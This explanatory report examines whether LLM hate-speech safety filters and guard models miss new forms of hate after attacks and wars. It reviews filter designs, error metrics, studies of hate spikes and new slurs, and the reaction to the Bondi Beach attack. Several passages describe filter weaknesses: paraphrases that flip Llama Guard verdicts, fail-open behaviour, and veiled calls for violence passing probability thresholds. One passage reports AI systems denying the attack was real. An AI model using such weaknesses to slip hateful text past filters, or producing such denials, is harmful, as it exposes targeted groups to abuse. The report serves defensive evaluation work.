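# Hate-speech filters for language models at the onset of offline crises

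## What a hate-speech filter does and what a crisis might change

Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation, though definitions vary. Companies that run chatbots and other products built on large language models try to keep it out of user requests and model outputs. Developers train the models themselves to refuse. A safety filter is a separate classifier that checks a deployed model's prompts or outputs and can block or flag them. Most such filters learn from past examples that people collected and labelled. An attack, a killing or a war can change within days whom people abuse online and what words they use, so a filter trained on last year's examples may make more mistakes. Researchers have partly tested whether this happens, mostly on social media posts and much less on chatbots.

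### One message through a chatbot

Suppose that a few hours after an attack, a user asks a chatbot to write a post demanding the expulsion of everyone who shares the suspect's religion. The chatbot runs on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models. Classifiers rate the prompt's severity as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. The filter acts when the severity reaches a threshold, which Microsoft sets by default at medium for hate in both prompts and outputs. Text that describes a group as inferior counts as medium, and a call for violence against a group counts as high. If the prompt reaches the threshold, the application receives an error and the user gets no answer.

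If the prompt passes, the model writes a reply or refuses, and the classifiers check that text too. If the filter blocks the reply, an application that waits for the whole text normally receives nothing, while one that streams it word by word shows the user the beginning and then stops. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, when the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error note that the developer has to look for.

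Prompt moderation checks whether the request is unsafe, while response moderation checks whether the reply is unsafe given the request (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Reconstructed*). A hateful request followed by a polite refusal should fail the prompt check and pass the response check.

Other companies leave more to the developer. OpenAI offers a moderation service that returns a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 in each category, for both the prompt and the reply. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so a flagged message may go to a human reviewer, into a log or straight to the user. Google's Gemini service has a hate-speech filter with three blocking levels, but Google's *Safety settings* lists it as off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers them safe enough without it. When a developer switches it on,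 the filter blocks text by the probability that it is hateful, whereas Microsoft's filter blocks by severity. A veiled call for violence could therefore pass Google's filter because the classifier gives it a low probability of being hateful.

The companies also define hate differently. OpenAI lists race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste, and classes abuse of any other group as harassment. Microsoft's list also includes personal appearance and body size. Neither list includes immigration status, so after a riot over asylum seekers, a filter may have to treat abuse of them as an attack on their nationality or ethnicity to count it as hate.

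### Counting a filter's errors

Every message that passes through a filter lands in one of four boxes, depending on whether it was harmful and whether the filter flagged it. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky, labelled them by hand and asked several general-purpose models to judge them under Bluesky's written rules. They looked for every kind of harm, of which hate is only one. The rates they report for Google's Gemini 3.5, the best of the models, imply these counts:

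| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Harmless posts | 15 | 958 | 973 |

Prevalence is the share of all messages that are hateful, which in this sample is 27 of 1,000, or 2.7%. Recall is the share of hateful messages that the filter catches, 18 of 27, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful messages that it flags, 15 of 973, or about 1.5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are hateful, 18 of 33, or 55%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.60. Because the sample has only 27 hateful messages, catching or missing one more changes recall by almost four percentage points.

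Lowering a filter's threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless text. Bluesky's own moderation system was cautious in the same test, raising no false alarms and catching 12% of the hate speech.

The F1 score can mislead in a crisis because it changes with the share of posts that are harmful, even if the filter's recall and false positive rate stay the same. If harmful posts tripled to 81 in 1,000 and those two rates did not change, Gemini would miss 27 harmful posts instead of 9, yet its precision would rise to about 79% and its F1 score to about 0.72.

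A high F1 score can also hide a high false positive rate. The same model had an F1 score of 0.92 on a second set of posts, which Bluesky had already moderated and 84% of which were harmful. But its reported precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly two thirds of the harmless posts. These were hard cases, because they had already triggered one moderation system.

### What the filters learned, and when

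The oldest filter design still in use is a small classifier trained on labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two apart. The policy itself is not part of the training data. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but they have to be retrained when the policy changes. A well-known example is Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's unit Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives its last day of service as December 31, 2026. Microsoft's filters are also trained classifiers, which the company trained and tested in eight languages. Microsoft does not use customers' prompts to improve the filters without consent, so a slur that starts to appear in those prompts is not automatically added to the training data.

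A moderation API is a filter that a company runs on its own servers and that developers call over the internet. OpenAI released its current moderation model on September 26, 2024 and built it on GPT-4o, then its main general model. The training data combined public text, material from partners and users, expert labels and synthetic examples, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). That document dates from June 2026, but its test results are from the 2024 release. The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The model scored 0.950 on sexual content but 0.790 on hate and 0.711 on hateful threats, even though the test data came from the filter's own period.

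Guard models are language models trained or prompted to act as safety filters. Meta's Llama Guard series is the best known. A typical guard model reads a prompt, or a prompt and its reply, and predicts one word, "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that word serves as the score. Lek and colleagues argue that training a model to predict this one word rewards shortcuts. In one of their examples, the position of the phrase "credit card details" was enough to change the verdict. They also list distribution shift, any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it now receives, as a known weakness of guard models.

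Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested how much guard models' verdicts depend on wording. They had a language model paraphrase chatbot replies, then scored the paraphrases with six guard models, using a threshold of 0.5. For half of the replies that the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had confidently scored as unsafe, at least one paraphrase was scored as safe. Flips from confidently safe to unsafe occurred for 0.25% of replies. A small model both wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning, so some flips may reflect real changes of meaning. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a guard model will recognise an old idea in new words.

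Developers have greatly enlarged the training sets for these filters. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists about 14,000 training examples for the first Llama Guard in 2023, 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in 2025 and 2.80 million for YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard model built on Alibaba's Qwen 3. A larger training set can still be out of date. OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models, gives Llama Guard 4 a release date of April 30, 2025 and a knowledge cutoff of August 2024, so its knowledge was already eight months old at release.

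The labelled examples used to train a filter also date from a particular time. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the games company Roblox trained its guard model on about 384,000 examples. Some came from three public datasets published in 2023 and 2024. For the rest, one language model wrote hostile prompts from the policy document, other models answered them, and further models labelled the results. The training data included no current user posts.

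The newest approach moves the policy out of the training data and into the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies to the text, and returns a verdict. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with "prebaked" guard models, whose definitions of harm are fixed. An operator can rewrite the policy and apply it the same day. The Bluesky test showed that general models can do the same job without special training. Every model tested there had a better F1 score with detailed rules than with category names alone, and the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged.

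This flexibility takes time and computing power, and OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In some domains, including biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses small classifiers to pick out relevant content and has a slower reasoning model review only that. If an operator built a hate filter this way, the reasoning model would never receive a new hateful phrase that the small classifier missed, even if its policy were up to date.

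Which kind of filter is most accurate depends heavily on the test. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters of various kinds. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful prompts with no false alarms. The best general model caught 93.5%, a difference that could be due to chance, and took almost four times as long. However, the prompts were all clear-cut, and none came from real deployment traffic. On the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from. Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Guard models seem to do well on the categories they were trained on and poorly on others. The Bluesky test is closer to crisis conditions than *BELLS-O* because its posts came from a live stream, but they were written for other people and were not requests to a chatbot.

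### Onset, and three separate claims

The age of a filter matters most at onset, the first hours to weeks after an offline event, before anyone has updated the filter for it. The events considered here are attacks, killings, wars and riots. The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful comparison, although it was not an act of violence and had no single starting hour. It also led to hostility toward particular groups and to new words, and it lasted long enough for researchers to collect and label a lot of data.

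The worry about filters at the onset of a crisis rests on three claims, any of which could be false. One is that hate speech itself changes after such events. It may change in amount, in composition (how it divides among targets and themes) or in wording, and these changes affect a filter differently. If people post three times as much of the same abuse about the same group, more of it gets through, but recall may not change. If they target a group that hardly appears in the training data, or use a nickname coined that week, recall may well fall.

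The claim that classifiers trained earlier make more errors on the changed speech needs separate evidence. New hate speech may reuse slurs that were common in a filter's training data, and a filter built on a large language model may infer the meaning of a new phrase from its context. A filter could also flag harmless messages because they name a group that is suddenly in the news. A fair test would keep the classifier and its threshold fixed, run it on labelled messages from before and after the event, and report recall and the false positive rate separately, because an F1 score could change with the prevalence of hate speech alone.

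Finally, the same has to happen in the traffic of deployed language models. People write social media posts for an audience, but they ask a chatbot to explain, draft or translate something, and an event may change those requests much less or in other ways. Half of the filter's work is checking text that the model wrote, and a model trained before the event may go on writing much as it did. Some developers will have no hate filter running. No public study appears to have measured a deployed model's hate filter before and after a violent event, so the answer for chatbots has to be inferred from tests on social media posts and from what researchers know about how people use chatbots.

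## How the amount and targets of online hate change after an event

Of the three claims, the best supported is that hate speech changes after violent events. Researchers have counted hateful posts around killings, terrorist attacks, elections and wars, and usually found a rise within days. How large the rise is, how long it lasts and which groups are targeted vary widely between events. The counts also depend on the classifiers or keyword lists used and on how researchers define hate.

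### Spikes in hate communities

For *Offline events and online hate* (2023), Lupu, Sear and colleagues collected 59 million English-language posts from June 2019 to December 2020. The posts came from 1,150 hate communities, which were pages, channels and message boards where at least two of the 20 latest posts were hateful when the team found them. The communities were on Facebook, Instagram and the Russian network VKontakte, which moderate hateful content to varying degrees, and on Gab, Telegram and 4chan, which moderate it much less. Four annotators labelled 31,323 posts by hand, and the team used these to train and test a separate classifier for each of seven types of hate. Most posts in the communities contained none of the seven types.

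The team then looked for the largest jumps in each type and read 500 flagged posts from around each jump to work out what had caused it. Four events in 2020 stood out.

| Event | Change in the number of hateful posts, by type |
|---|---|
| Assassination of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, January | Religion +90%, antisemitism +65% |
| Refugee crisis at the Turkish-Greek border, late February | Large rise for immigration, little change in other types |
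| Police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, May | Race +250%, gender identity and sexual orientation +75%, ethnicity and nationalism +60%, gender +50%, antisemitism +40% |
| US election, November | Gender identity and sexual orientation over +100%, immigration +50%, gender up soon after, race little changed |

The baseline is the average for the week before the event, except for the election, where it is the level a month earlier. Hateful posts of all types combined rose from about 20,000 a day at the start of the study to a peak of about 50,000, then fell to about 25,000 by the end. At the end of 2020, racial hate was still at about twice its level before Floyd's death.

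The size of the increase also varied by platform. On Facebook, posts with racial hate increased tenfold within days of Floyd's death and were still five times the earlier level a month later. 4chan had the largest increase in absolute numbers and supplied most of the data, so the overall percentages mainly reflect 4chan. There was little change on VKontakte, perhaps because its users follow American politics less closely.

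The number of hateful posts can rise while their prevalence, or share of all posts, falls. In the first days of the protests over George Floyd's death, hateful posts increased faster than other posts, so prevalence rose. Around the election, hateful posts also increased, but other posts increased faster, so prevalence fell. A filter with constant recall and false positive rate would therefore have become more precise in June and less precise in November.

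Lupu and colleagues started from the spikes and then looked for causes, so their four events cannot be used to estimate how often an event leads to a spike. They describe one event that clearly did not lead to one. On March 13, 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor, a Black woman, in her home. The hate communities discussed her death only a little. The national media also paid it little attention in the following weeks, when the first pandemic lockdowns began, and Lupu and colleagues suspect that media attention partly explains the difference between events.

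### How reliably attacks set off a burst

Measuring how often attacks lead to spikes requires starting with a list of attacks. In *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?*, Scharwächter and Müller (2020) studied 17 Islamist attacks in Western Europe and North America between 2015 and 2017 that each wounded at least ten people. They counted daily Twitter (now X) posts with the hashtag #stopislam and compared each day's count with the average of the previous 30 days. An attack counted as a trigger if the number of posts exceeded a high threshold on the day of the attack or in the next seven days.

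Some attacks will pass this test by luck. If the busiest 5% of days fell independently of one another, any eight-day window would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of containing at least one. In the data, such a day followed about 60% of the attacks. When the threshold was lowered to the busiest 15% of days, the figure was 90%, but luck alone would produce about 73%. By this simple calculation, the 90% figure is weaker evidence than the 60% figure.

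Scharwächter and Müller's test combined 32 marks and allowed for busy days coming in clusters. It gave a p-value of 0.03, so a pattern this unusual would turn up about 3% of the time if attacks and bursts were unrelated. The result held for windows of four to eight days, but their main test no longer detected it at nine days or more. That fits a short burst, because a longer window is more likely to include a burst by chance.

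The same test found no reliable link between the attacks and #notinmyname, a hashtag that Muslims have used to disown terrorism. Posts with that hashtag seem to have peaked after attacks until mid-2016 and then stopped doing so. Hashtags fall out of use, and a test that covers three years can miss a reaction that used different words each time. Even the #stopislam result is weak evidence of how much hate there was, because many people used the hashtag to condemn it.

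Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online*, estimated how much hateful speech changed after 13 attacks in 2016 and 2017. Eight of the attacks were Islamist, and the researchers classed the other five as Islamophobic, including the shooting at a mosque in Quebec City. They tracked 825 terms on Twitter and 1,257 on Reddit, and paid online workers to label each term by its target, its severity and whether it attacked or defended the group. For each term, they used a statistical model to predict how often people would have used it in the week after the attack if the attack had not happened. The model used data from the previous 11 weeks, comparable periods at other times and the general volume of news. The estimated effect is the difference between actual and predicted use.

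After Islamist attacks, the use of hate terms aimed at Muslims was 3.0% above the prediction on Twitter and 2.9% above it on Reddit. Terms that threatened or intimidated Muslims or Arabs rose more, by 10.1% and 6.2%, although the Twitter estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 18.9%. These figures are not comparable with the 250% for racial hate after Floyd's death. Olteanu and colleagues added 1,000 to every daily count before calculating the change, to stop rare terms from distorting the results. A term that went from 50 uses a day to 150 would therefore count as a rise of 9.5% instead of 200%.

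Attacks on Muslims had no consistent effect. Threatening terms rose after a man drove a van into worshippers near London's Finsbury Park mosque in June 2017, but fell on both Reddit and Twitter after a shooting in Olathe, Kansas, that February. Averaged over all five attacks, they rose on Reddit but not on Twitter. So it matters who attacked whom, and a company cannot assume that every attack involving a group will increase abuse of that group.

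Speech defending the targeted group also increases after some attacks. Olteanu and colleagues found that counter-hate terms, which people use to defend a group or condemn abuse of it, rose by 1.8% on Twitter and 2.9% on Reddit after Islamist attacks, again on the compressed scale, but did not rise after attacks on Muslims. Scharwächter and Müller cite an earlier study by Magdy, Darwish and Abokhodair of Twitter after the Paris attacks of November 2015. In that study, 21.5% of posts attacked Islam or Muslims and 55.6% defended them. Just after an event, a filter therefore receives many more messages that mention the group, and most of them may be friendly.

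Both Twitter studies are probably biased towards finding a rise. Olteanu and colleagues built their first list of terms partly from news stories about hate campaigns, and people write such stories about terms that surge. Scharwächter and Müller chose #stopislam because earlier researchers had seen it in anti-Muslim posts, including after some of the same attacks. But platforms delete some of the worst posts before researchers collect them, which hides part of the increase, so Olteanu and colleagues trust their estimates of increases more than their estimates of decreases.

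### Hate against groups outside the event

The rise in racial hate during protests over the police killing of a Black man is unsurprising. Hate over gender identity and sexual orientation also rose by 75%, which is harder to explain, and Lupu and colleagues leave the question open. The other events they studied offer some clues. Around the election, users directed anti-gay and anti-trans slurs at candidates, parties and voters of all kinds, so the slurs had little to do with the targets' sexuality. After Soleimani's death, users speculated in antisemitic posts that Israel was behind the killing. Some of the gender hate after the election was aimed at Kamala Harris, the incoming vice president, and anti-immigrant posts increased when users guessed that Joe Biden would loosen immigration policy.

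A filter that can already detect a slur will probably catch it when users use it against a new target, but it may miss a rumour that blames Jews for an assassination without using a slur.

The average number of hate types in a hateful post fell slightly during both the Floyd protests and the election, so hate must have spread mostly through separate posts about different groups rather than posts that attacked several groups at once. An operator who updates a filter only for the group in the news would miss this spread to other groups.

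A rise in hate around the time of an event can have other causes. Religious hate, most of it anti-Muslim, jumped just before the US election, but Lupu and colleagues trace this to several events in Europe unrelated to the vote. The mix of targets after the Orlando nightclub shooting of June 2016 is easier to explain, because an Islamist gunman had attacked a gay venue. Olteanu and colleagues found that both hostile and supportive terms increased for Muslims and for gay people at the same time.

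War can also make online hate more one-sided. Nefriana, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Patterns of Extremist Discourse on Facebook*, followed 32 Facebook groups from July 2023 to June 2024, a period that includes the Hamas-led attack on Israel of October 7, 2023 and the first months of the war in Gaza. They sorted the groups by hand into those hostile to Israel or Jews, those hostile to Palestinians or Muslims, and those hostile to both. When the war began, the groups hostile to both sides lost much of their share of posts, mostly to groups hostile to Israel or Jews. This shift partly reversed around April 2024, when Israeli troops withdrew from the Gazan city of Khan Yunis.

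Because these figures are shares, the share for one type of group could fall even if those groups posted as much as before. The team found its groups by searching for hostile slogans in October and November 2023, which favours groups that the war had made active. The labels describe whole groups, so the figures include many posts that contain no hate.

### German Facebook and Telegram after October 7

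The October 7 attack killed around 1,200 people, and Israel's offensive in Gaza killed tens of thousands of Palestinians over the following months and years. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (Wiedemann and Wehrend, 2026) looked more closely at themes in 125,718 German-language posts that mentioned Jews, Israel or Zionism in the three months before and after the attack. Wiedemann and Wehrend had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss 120b label every post using a codebook of 26 kinds of antisemitism.

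| | Facebook | Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about Jews or Israel | 58,411 | 67,307 |
| Posts after the attack, relative to before | 3.7 times | 9.4 times |
| Share labelled antisemitic, whole period | 1.7% | 15.9% |
| Leading theme after the attack | Israel commits genocide | Jewish power and conspiracy |
| Themes that gained share | Genocide; Jews or Israelis as evil, as immoral, as child murderers | Genocide; Israel as solely to blame, as having no right to exist, as a terrorist state, as like the Nazis |
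| Themes that lost share | Boycott calls, insults, comparisons with apartheid | Conspiracy; Jews as foreign, as evil, as liars |

The number of posts in every theme grew on both platforms, as expected when people post four or nine times as much about the subject. Each theme's share of all posts about Jews or Israel on that platform is more informative. The conspiracy theme on Telegram grew in number but lost share, though it remained the largest theme there.

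Wiedemann and Wehrend conclude that Telegram and Facebook became more alike after the attack. Before it, Telegram was full of old stereotypes about Jewish power, while Facebook had little antisemitism of any kind. Afterwards, accusations against Israel spread on Telegram, and some of the old stereotypes became more common on Facebook.

The Telegram half of this conclusion is stronger because the model was fairly reliable at spotting genocide accusations and conspiracy claims, the largest themes. It was poor at recognising the three older stereotypes that grew on Facebook, and it often confused "evil" with conspiracy claims and genocide accusations. Some of the apparent revival of old stereotypes on Facebook could therefore be mislabelled genocide accusations. At least one Telegram theme is also unreliable, since the model almost never agreed with the human expert on which posts blamed Israel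 alone for the conflict.

### Whether an accusation of genocide is antisemitic

Most of the change on Facebook depends on how one defines antisemitism. Two definitions dominate the academic debate, and both are contested. The working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) describes antisemitism as a certain perception of Jews, which people may express as hatred toward them, and lists examples, several of them about Israel. Many institutions use this definition, but critics argue that the examples don't clearly separate hostility to Jews from legitimate criticism of Israeli policy.

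The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews", or against Jewish institutions because they are Jewish. It distinguishes antisemitism, both classic and about Israel, from criticism of Israel that is not antisemitic in itself, and it leaves many borderline cases to context. Wiedemann and Wehrend started from the IHRA definition. They note that the Jerusalem Declaration is hard to apply to large collections of text because it often depends on the speaker's intent, which a post may not reveal. This difficulty is a practical reason for choosing one definition over the other, but it doesn't show which is right.

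Wiedemann and Wehrend's codebook counts a post as antisemitic if it accuses Israel, Israelis or Jews of committing or pursuing genocide against Palestinians. Some of these posts use the war to portray Jews as a murderous people or speak of a "Holocaust 2.0", so excluding the whole category would hide real hatred. Others may only state a view about a government's conduct that lawyers and historians also debate. Wiedemann and Wehrend acknowledge that a growing number of observers think the war came to meet the criteria for genocide, but argue that it probably did not yet meet them in the period they studied, which ended on January 7, 2024.

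The timing supports their case less than it may seem to. Someone who made the accusation too early may have been prejudiced, misinformed, or afraid of where the war was heading. An accurate accusation can still be antisemitic if the speaker blames Jews in general. A single category for all such accusations therefore confuses whether Israel committed genocide with whether a given post attacks Jews.

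Without the category, the count excludes the theme that dominated Facebook after the attack, and the surge there shrinks. The finding for Telegram would change less, because the claim that Jews secretly control the world is antisemitic under either definition. Companies that build hate filters face the same choice. OpenAI's filter, for example, covers attacks on people for their nationality, so it has to distinguish attacks on Israelis from accusations against their government. Two evaluators who used different definitions could test the same filter on the same posts and report very different recall.

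### Bondi Beach, December 2025

On December 14, 2025, two gunmen inspired by the Islamic State group killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Within weeks, several organisations published figures on the online reaction. Some tried to count all posts of a certain kind, and others collected examples by hand.

Israel's Ministry for Diaspora Affairs and Combating Antisemitism ran the main systematic count. It tracks posts that contain terms found almost only in antisemitic speech, such as slurs and the language of Holocaust denial. ynetnews' *Antisemitic online posts in Australia surged 420% after Sydney terror attack* reports that the ministry found 2,700 to 3,300 such posts a day in Australia before the attack, 17,100 on the day and more than 21,500 the next day. The number then fell somewhat but stayed at about five times the earlier level. The shooting began at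 about 6:45 in the evening in Sydney, so the first day's increase built up in about five hours if the ministry counts days in Sydney time, or about 14 if it uses Israeli time, and both are far less time than anyone would need to retrain a filter.

The ministry is a party to the political argument, and its minister used the figures to criticise the Australian government. An advantage of its method is that it used the same list of terms before and after the attack. But a fixed list misses hate expressed in other words and picks up posts that quote a slur to condemn it.

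Online hate was already high before the Bondi attack. Australian Catholic University's *How online hate works* describes a study of antisemitic and anti-Muslim networks in Australia, based on 1.5 million interactions on X and about 57,000 posts on Tumblr. The number of users in these networks grew 5.4 times between 2022 and 2025, and users who had been active before October 7, 2023 became six times more toxic afterwards. The October 7 attack on Israel may not account for all of these increases, since much else happened in those three years. The surge after Bondi would look smaller against a baseline from late 2025 than against one from 2022.

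Muslims also became targets. City Hub's *"Horrifying" Increase In Islamophobia Since Bondi Attack* reports that submissions from the public to the Islamophobia Register Australia rose from an average of 1.5 a day to more than 18. Australia's Special Envoy to Combat Islamophobia, in *Radical extremist Islamic hatred obscures anti Muslim hate* (2026), gave a figure of 740% for the fortnight after the attack. The register's numbers are counts of submissions, not posts, and they depend on how many people know of the register and decide to report, which may change after an attack.

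The hand-picked collections are much smaller. The Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian charity, began collecting within 15 minutes of the attack. Its *Bondi Beach Chanukah Massacre* describes the first 265 items and warns that they are not meant to represent social media as a whole. A later collection ran to January 11 and reached 653 items, 515 of them antisemitic. Narunsky's *An 'all-out assault' on the Jewish community* reports that 122 items blamed someone other than the gunmen, often Israel or its intelligence service, 75 justified the killings, 66 played them down, 18 claimed that the attack was staged and 17 celebrated it.

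*Bondi Beach Terror Attack* (2026), by CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, covers 87 posts and 77 comments in English, French and Arabic from the first ten days after the attack. CyberWell checked each one by hand against an expanded version of the IHRA definition and reports that most glorified violence, justified it or called for more. In the Online Hate Prevention Institute's collection, 92 of 515 items (18%) celebrated or justified the attack. Both organisations covered the same event on many of the same platforms, so the difference probably comes from how and where they searched. That difference is a good reason not to generalise from either collection to all online hate.

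Views are just as lopsided. Of the more than 8.1 million views on CyberWell's 164 items, 4.1 million were of a single post that mocked a survivor's injuries, so leaving out that post would cut the total by about half.

Small collections are better at showing what kinds of hate exist. CyberWell found users who wrote a juice-box emoji in place of "Jews" and others who turned the shooting into a video-game joke. Both organisations found the false claim that one gunman was an Israeli named David Cohen. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes an X account that praised the attacker as a hero on December 14 and claimed on December 16 that he was Jewish. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's full report also describes several generative AI systems that produced answers denying the attack was real, a claim the institute counts as antisemitic when users make it.

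In a more careful comparison in that report, the institute measured the density of hate in comments under Facebook posts. It was almost the same under posts by Jewish targets as under posts by Muslim targets. Under posts from neutral sources, anti-Muslim hate was a third lower than antisemitism. A search for antisemitic examples alone would have missed the anti-Muslim hate.

### Classifiers as the measuring instrument

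Two of these studies, by Lupu and colleagues and by Wiedemann and Wehrend, counted hate with classifiers, so their counts leave out any new forms of hate that the classifiers missed. It would be circular to treat such a count as a full record of what changed and then use it to judge how well classifiers, such as safety filters, cope with the change.

The number of posts a classifier flags equals its recall times the number of hateful posts, plus its false positive rate times the number of harmless ones. Any of these four quantities can change in a crisis. The invented numbers below show how the count could overstate or understate the amount of hate.

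| | Before | After: new hate escapes | After: more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Hateful posts | 500 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Flagged posts | 590 | 2,040 | 2,910 |

In the middle column, hate rises sixfold, but the researcher measures a 3.5-fold rise. In the last column, hate triples, but the researcher measures a 4.9-fold rise because the classifier also flags harmless posts about the group in the news. Someone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the second crisis was worse.

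The findings are still informative despite this circularity. The classifier detected 250% more racial hate after Floyd's death, which means that much of that hate must have resembled the examples it was trained on. This is evidence against the worst case, in which filters suddenly stop recognising hate, but it does not show how much hate the classifier missed.

Lupu and colleagues report an accuracy between 91.7% and 98.3% for their seven classifiers, but accuracy is a weak guide when most posts are harmless. Racism, the most common type of hate, appears in nearly 7 million of the 59 million posts, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about racism 88% of the time on such data. The team also split its labelled posts so that the training and test sets had a similar mix of hate types, which does not test how well a classifier trained on earlier posts works on later ones.

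In the German study, Wiedemann and Wehrend drew on research about antisemitism published after October 7 to write their codebook, and they used a model that OpenAI released in 2025. A filter in service on October 8, 2023 could have used neither. This hindsight makes their results a better record of what changed, but a poor guide to what a filter would have caught at the time.

Hand-checking can test classifiers independently, but the errors it can find depend on which posts people read. Lupu and colleagues read 500 flagged posts around each spike, which let them rule out that the spikes were mostly false alarms or had nothing to do with the events. They could not find hate that the classifiers had missed, because that requires reading posts the classifiers did not flag.

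Where hate is rare, checking how much of it a classifier missed takes a lot of reading. If a researcher reads 500 random posts that the classifier passed and finds no hate, the true rate among passed posts could still be as high as 3 in 500, or 0.6%, by a standard rule of thumb. On German Facebook, where the model passed about 57,000 posts, that rate would mean about 340 missed posts, a third as many as the 1,028 it flagged. Wiedemann and Wehrend had an expert label 803 posts, about half of them chosen at random. Only 335 came from Facebook, and at a prevalence of 1.7%, the random half of those would contain about three antisemitic posts. They chose the rest of the 803 posts with the help of the models' labels, so those posts are less likely to include a form of hate that every model overlooked.

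People compiled the Bondi collections by looking for hate themselves instead of relying on a classifier, so they could notice an emoji or a rumour that no training set contained. The collections are evidence that some of the hate after an attack is unfamiliar, but they don't measure how common that kind is. A search that begins with keywords, as CyberWell's did, can also still miss hate that nobody thought to search for. Collecting early helps too, because platforms had removed almost 59% of CyberWell's items by the time of its report, and a researcher who started then would never have seen them.

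The cleanest design would be to draw posts at random from before and after an event and have people label them without knowing the dates. At the rate of hate speech on German Facebook, a researcher would need almost 6,000 posts from each period to find 100 hateful ones. In the hate communities that Lupu and colleagues studied, where the classifiers flagged about a third of posts at the start of the study, about 300 would be enough. The labels would still depend on who reads the posts. Wiedemann and Wehrend's two coders used the same codebook but disagreed about whether a post was antisemitic in about one case out of seven.

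## How the words of hate change after an event

A filter trained before an event may still catch most of a surge in hate if people express it in familiar words. New words and new uses of old words are harder to catch. People may coin a word, or an existing word may gain an insulting meaning. A word can also keep its meaning but become more hostile or more friendly, which is known as a polarity shift. A neutral name, such as that of a town, a suspect or a product, may become a way to refer to a group or accuse it of something. These changes cause different problems for a classifier, and some take years while others take days.

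### New words

On October 29, 2023, three weeks after the Hamas-led attack on Israel, someone on a loosely moderated platform used an old acronym that calls for killing Jews and said younger users now had a different one. *Seeking optimal Human/Machine collaborative practice in antisemitic terminology detection* (Melillo, Emami and colleagues) cites the post as an example of a new term replacing an old one. The post does not show when the new acronym was coined or whether the war had anything to do with it.

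A language model has a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments, and it splits any other word into fragments from that list. BERT, a 2018 model from Google that underlies many research classifiers, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Each entry has a set of numbers that the model learned from texts containing it. For a newly coined word, the model has to combine the numbers for the fragments with those for the surrounding words. In *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection* (2024), Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues judged that this works poorly for antisemitic code words. They enlarged BERT's vocabulary to 55,000 entries and trained the model further on 56,000 posts from fringe platforms.

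The effect of splitting a coined insult into fragments probably depends on the fragments. If the insult contains a known slur, the slur may survive as a fragment and help the filter detect the message. A blend of two harmless words contains no such clue, and an acronym carries even less information about its meaning.

Fillies and Paschke (2025), in *Youth language and emerging slurs*, tested BERT-based detectors on slurs that had recently appeared in young people's language. They compared four detectors, three from research and one commercial, on three test sets. One contained emerging hate terms, one contained established hate terms, and one checked for overfitting, which is when a model learns its training examples too closely to handle others. Comparing results on emerging and established terms shows whether a detector struggles with new words in particular or with hate terms in general.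 They conclude that young people's language affects how well detectors work, and they trained a classifier specifically on it as a remedy. The study covers only slurs, and youth slang builds up in ordinary times, so the results may not apply to words that spread after an attack.

### Old words with new meanings

In Britain, "gammon" means ham, but it has also become an insult for red-faced white men with right-wing views. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of a word that changed in several ways at once, gaining a new meaning, moving into political discussion and becoming more negative. Whether the insult counts as hate speech is debatable, since it targets political views but also refers to skin colour.

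Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that classifiers rely too much on a word's older associations because the training data contains more examples of them. A classifier trained on text where "gammon" appears mostly in recipes would then treat the insult as a remark about food. They offer this to explain why many models were worse at detecting hate in newer posts, but did not test it on individual words.

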